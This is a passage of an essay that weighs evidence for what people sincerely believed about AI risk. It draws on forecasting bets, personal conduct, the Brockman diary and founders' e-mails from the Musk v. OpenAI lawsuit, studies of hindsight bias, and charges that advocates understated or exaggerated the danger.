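Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation, which Christiano called "epistemic credit", rather than money. Yudkowsky had given a 16% chance that an AI would win gold, and Christiano 8%. Christiano measured the credit by comparing the probabilities they had given to the actual outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as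 much as him after a gold medal. When a commenter objected that neither man had put much work into the question, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little.

In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's system had reached that standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI had announced the same result for its own system two days earlier. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both systems solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. Christiano's own 8% estimate had been ordinary among specialists. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, experts gave gold by 2025 a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters gave it 2.3%,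 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Even in this carefully stated disagreement, Yudkowsky and Christiano had different deadlines. Yudkowsky had written of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the July 2025 contest. Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a newer model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

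Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a probability of at least 16%, which is compatible with thinking it would probably not happen, so it would be wrong to say he predicted it. The result also can't show whether either man was sincere in 2021, because a forecast can turn out right or wrong whether or not the forecaster believed it.

The bet is even weaker evidence of what Christiano and Yudkowsky believed about catastrophe. Christiano called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk.

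Christiano revealed more by saying in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. He said it might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. A historian can learn two of his credences from this, and what he counted as evidence for them.

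### Betting on the end of the world

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University with a perfect record in public bets, thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky's fears are fanciful. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the terms of their bet. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the world ended. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

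The minimum credence in doom that this bet implies depends on how much Yudkowsky discounted future money. If a dollar in 2030 was worth as much to him as a dollar in 2017, he should have accepted only if he put the chance of doom by 2030 at 50% or more, since he would then expect to repay no more than $100. But most people prefer to have money sooner. If he discounted the future by 3% a year, $200 in 2030 was worth about $136 to him in 2017, and the minimum falls to about 27%. At 5.5% a year, the $200 was worth about $100, and he could have accepted without fearing AI at all.

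The bet doesn't establish even that bound once it is compared with a loan, because a bank loan wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either. Whatever Yudkowsky believed about AI, a loan was the better deal if he could borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation, and the bet was a fairly cheap loan if he couldn't. Caplan himself regarded it as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

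The other stakes are little help in judging what Yudkowsky believed. He will lose face if he is wrong, but he can't gain credit for being right, because no one would be alive to give it. He was also half joking, and made Caplan announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world. And the terms cover only a narrow event, because Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI controls everything else.

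*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Greg Colburn accepted $250 on the same terms and will owe $500 in 2030. Because the debt doubles in less than four years, the bet is like a loan with an annual interest rate more than 19% above inflation. That is better evidence of fear than Yudkowsky's bet, though some people pay nearly as high a rate on their credit cards.

A bet is better evidence of belief when the winner can spend the money. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded a large funder of AI safety research, has a bet with Caplan on whether the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky hasn't decided whether the change would be good or bad. The bet is therefore evidence of how transformative Karnofsky thinks AI will be, but not of how much he fears it.

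### Conduct

Caplan also argues from how worried people live. He says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would do so if they took their own view seriously.

This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain that the world will end soon, but it has little force against someone with a p(doom) of 20%, who would still expect an 80% chance of having to repay the money. Similarly, if a worker thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone before they retire, their pension loses only a fifth of its expected value, compared with nearly all of it at 99%. So if a worried writer keeps paying into a pension, that is good evidence against a credence of 99% but hardly any against 20%. People who want to prevent the catastrophe also have a reason to avoid ruinous debt, since bankruptcy would make it harder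 to keep working or persuade anyone.

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied similar reasoning to whole markets. If investors expected either extinction or explosive growth within a few decades, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up long-term interest rates. Rates were too low to fit that expectation. This is evidence about investors in general, and a few thousand forum users could all be sincerely worried without affecting bond prices.

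Careers can be stronger evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.) Someone only pretending to worry would hardly have done that. But his choice doesn't show how likely he thought a disaster was, and he could have refused on the principle that companies shouldn't buy silence. Choosing to work on AI risk in 2003, when it meant low pay and some ridicule, is also stronger evidence of concern than choosing it in 2026, when it could mean a large salary at a famous company.

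Founding an AI company is especially hard to interpret as evidence of belief. OpenAI's founders decided that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. People might make that decision because they fear the technology and want to control it themselves, or because they want to be rich.

The general objection to using conduct as evidence is that people act against beliefs they hold, as smokers and Schwitzgebel's Juliet do. This objection is much stronger when conduct is used to disprove a belief than when it is used to support one. Many people fail to live by their beliefs, so inconsistency is weak evidence of insincerity, but few people give up most of their wealth for a belief they don't hold.

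### Brockman's journal and the founders' e-mails

Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued, claiming that the others had promised to keep it a nonprofit while secretly planning to turn it into a business. The lawsuit brought out private e-mails and Brockman's journal, which ran to hundreds of pages, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*.

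Some of these records concern the danger of AI. The judge, Gonzalez Rogers (2026), writes in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the founders feared AI's "unconstrained potential", and quotes their agreement that "safety should be a first-class requirement". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints notes of a September 2017 call in which Sutskever suggests that the mission could be "to minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI".

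The public couldn't hear that call, so the remark is good evidence that the founders didn't invent the fear for publicity. But Musk could hear it, and he was the largest donor and had warned about AI for years, so Sutskever had a reason to describe the mission in those terms. Similar caution applies to an e-mail from July 2017, which OpenAI has also published, in which Sutskever wrote that there was "reason to believe" AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. He may well have believed it, but he wrote it in an exchange about how to pay for computing power.

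Musk's lawyers mainly used the records to show what the founders intended. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November, after he and Altman told Musk they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a kind of for-profit company. He also wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie".

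OpenAI responded by publishing more of the entries. It said that Musk was demanding that Brockman and Sutskever formally commit to the nonprofit, on terms that included two more board seats for him, and that Brockman was explaining why they shouldn't promise something they might not do. The entry continues with what they could truthfully say instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went.

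The longer text supports this reading of "cannot say". It also changes the meaning of another line, in which Brockman writes that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". Just before this, he says he "can't see us turning this into a for-profit without a very nasty fight", so he seems to be imagining what Musk could say if they made that change. As with Roko's post, quoting the consequence without the condition makes it sound like a confession. But the longer text doesn't clear Brockman completely. He had already assured Musk that he would like to continue with the nonprofit, and the same entry says that "the true answer is that we want him out".

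Musk's lawyers also quoted Musk selectively. They quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially" a "philanthropic endeavor", and the judge's order repeats the second phrase. But in the call notes, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit" to something that is essentially philanthropic and also a "B-corp or C-corp or something".

The court never decided what the founders had believed, so the case doesn't prove that they lied or that they didn't. When Gonzalez Rogers sent it to trial in January 2026, she wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, but at that stage a judge has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, in this case Musk's. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in May the jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, without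 ruling on the merits. The verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Audience and mood shape private notes too, so a diary is very good evidence that its author had a thought but weaker evidence that the author settled on it. Brockman testified that his journal was a stream of disorganised thoughts that sometimes contradicted each other (The Verge's *We are now discussing Brockman's journal*). That description suited his defence, but the entries support it. In one he calls it "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk, and days later he writes that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He probably meant both when he wrote them.

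Brockman also wrote down what other people said, often without quotation marks, and OpenAI had to colour Musk's remarks purple to distinguish them. After describing a conversation with Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, Brockman wrote down the question of why Musk wouldn't put in personal money "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first". This is Caplan's argument from conduct, made in private about a founder of the company, but the question may have been Zilis's rather than Brockman's.

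Wanting money also doesn't show that somebody's fear of AI is fake, because a person can want to be rich and still think that AI might kill everyone. At the trial, Musk's lawyer contrasted the line about $1 billion with Brockman's stake in OpenAI, by then worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). That is evidence that Brockman also had a financial motive.

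### How well people remember their own predictions

Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, reports that Brockman also told the jury he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He was describing events from nearly nine years earlier with a fortune at stake, though people misremember their past beliefs even when they have nothing to gain.

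In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested how well people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the students to remember their answers. The students tended to recall giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought hadn't. Philip Tetlock later found the same tendency among professional political experts. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies of hindsight bias found a modest average effect, so memory is usually distorted but still has some value as evidence.

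Someone who gave AI a 10% chance of winning Olympiad gold may sincerely remember having said 25%. This hindsight bias should be a particular problem in 2026, because AI has advanced faster than most people forecast, and many of them will remember being less surprised than they were.

Testimony that embarrasses the witness deserves more trust. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result, Alexander Wei, who led the work, recalled that his PhD adviser had made him forecast AI's progress in mathematics in 2021. He had predicted a score of 30% on a much easier test by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic. Hindsight bias would have made him remember his forecast as closer to the actual result, and his adviser could have corrected him.

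### Understatement and exaggeration in public

Writers may also misstate their beliefs on purpose, and critics of AI risk advocates disagree about whether they overstate or understate them. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture accused people in their own field of understatement. They said they had met too many people who thought AGI development should stop but considered this infeasible. To keep their credibility, these people publicly asked only for milder measures and avoided saying anything strictly false. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leads others to believe something untrue.

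One reply is that "lying" is the wrong word, because someone who asks only for safety tests may imply, in Grice's sense, that tests would be enough, but doesn't say so. Advocates also have to choose which proposals to spend time on. Some did state the stronger view. In the same month, while defending voluntary safety policies for AI companies, Christiano wrote publicly that an effectively enforced global pause would reduce the risk further.

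The essay is a useful warning to historians that a policy proposal shows only what its author thought was worth asking for. To find out how much danger the author saw, a reader needs a passage where the author estimates it, preferably one written for colleagues.

Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, makes a related charge against the whole effective altruism movement. In *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023), she argues that from the beginning, its texts for the public and new recruits were about global poverty, while those for the core community were about AI and other threats to humanity's long-term future. In her view, the movement's interest in AI had been "hidden in plain sight" before around 2022, when outsiders thought it had suddenly turned to the subject.

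Defenders can point to the last three words. Much of the insider writing was on public websites, where outsiders could read it, and introductions to any subject start with its least strange parts. Global poverty was also the most popular single cause in the movement's own surveys for most of the 2010s, so many members who wrote about malaria nets meant what they wrote. These replies weaken the accusation of deceit more than Gleiberman's point about sources. An introductory page about malaria is still poor evidence of what the movement's leaders cared about most, and their forum posts are better.

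Others accuse the advocates of exaggerating for gain. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Strict rules would burden small rivals most. Geoffrey Hinton replied that his own case didn't fit this theory, because he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His departure is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show whether the executives who stayed were.

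People who understate the danger in public should sound more frightened in private, and people who exaggerate it should sound calmer. Coxon said that executives at Anthropic toned down their fears for the press, and Sutskever was talking about existential risk on a private call five years before ChatGPT. Both suggest that people understated the danger, or at least count against the idea that companies made the fear up. But Coxon was reporting other people's words, and the lawyers who searched OpenAI's files were looking for evidence about promises and money. The hundreds of unpublished pages could easily include one on which a founder admitted to not being very worried about AI.
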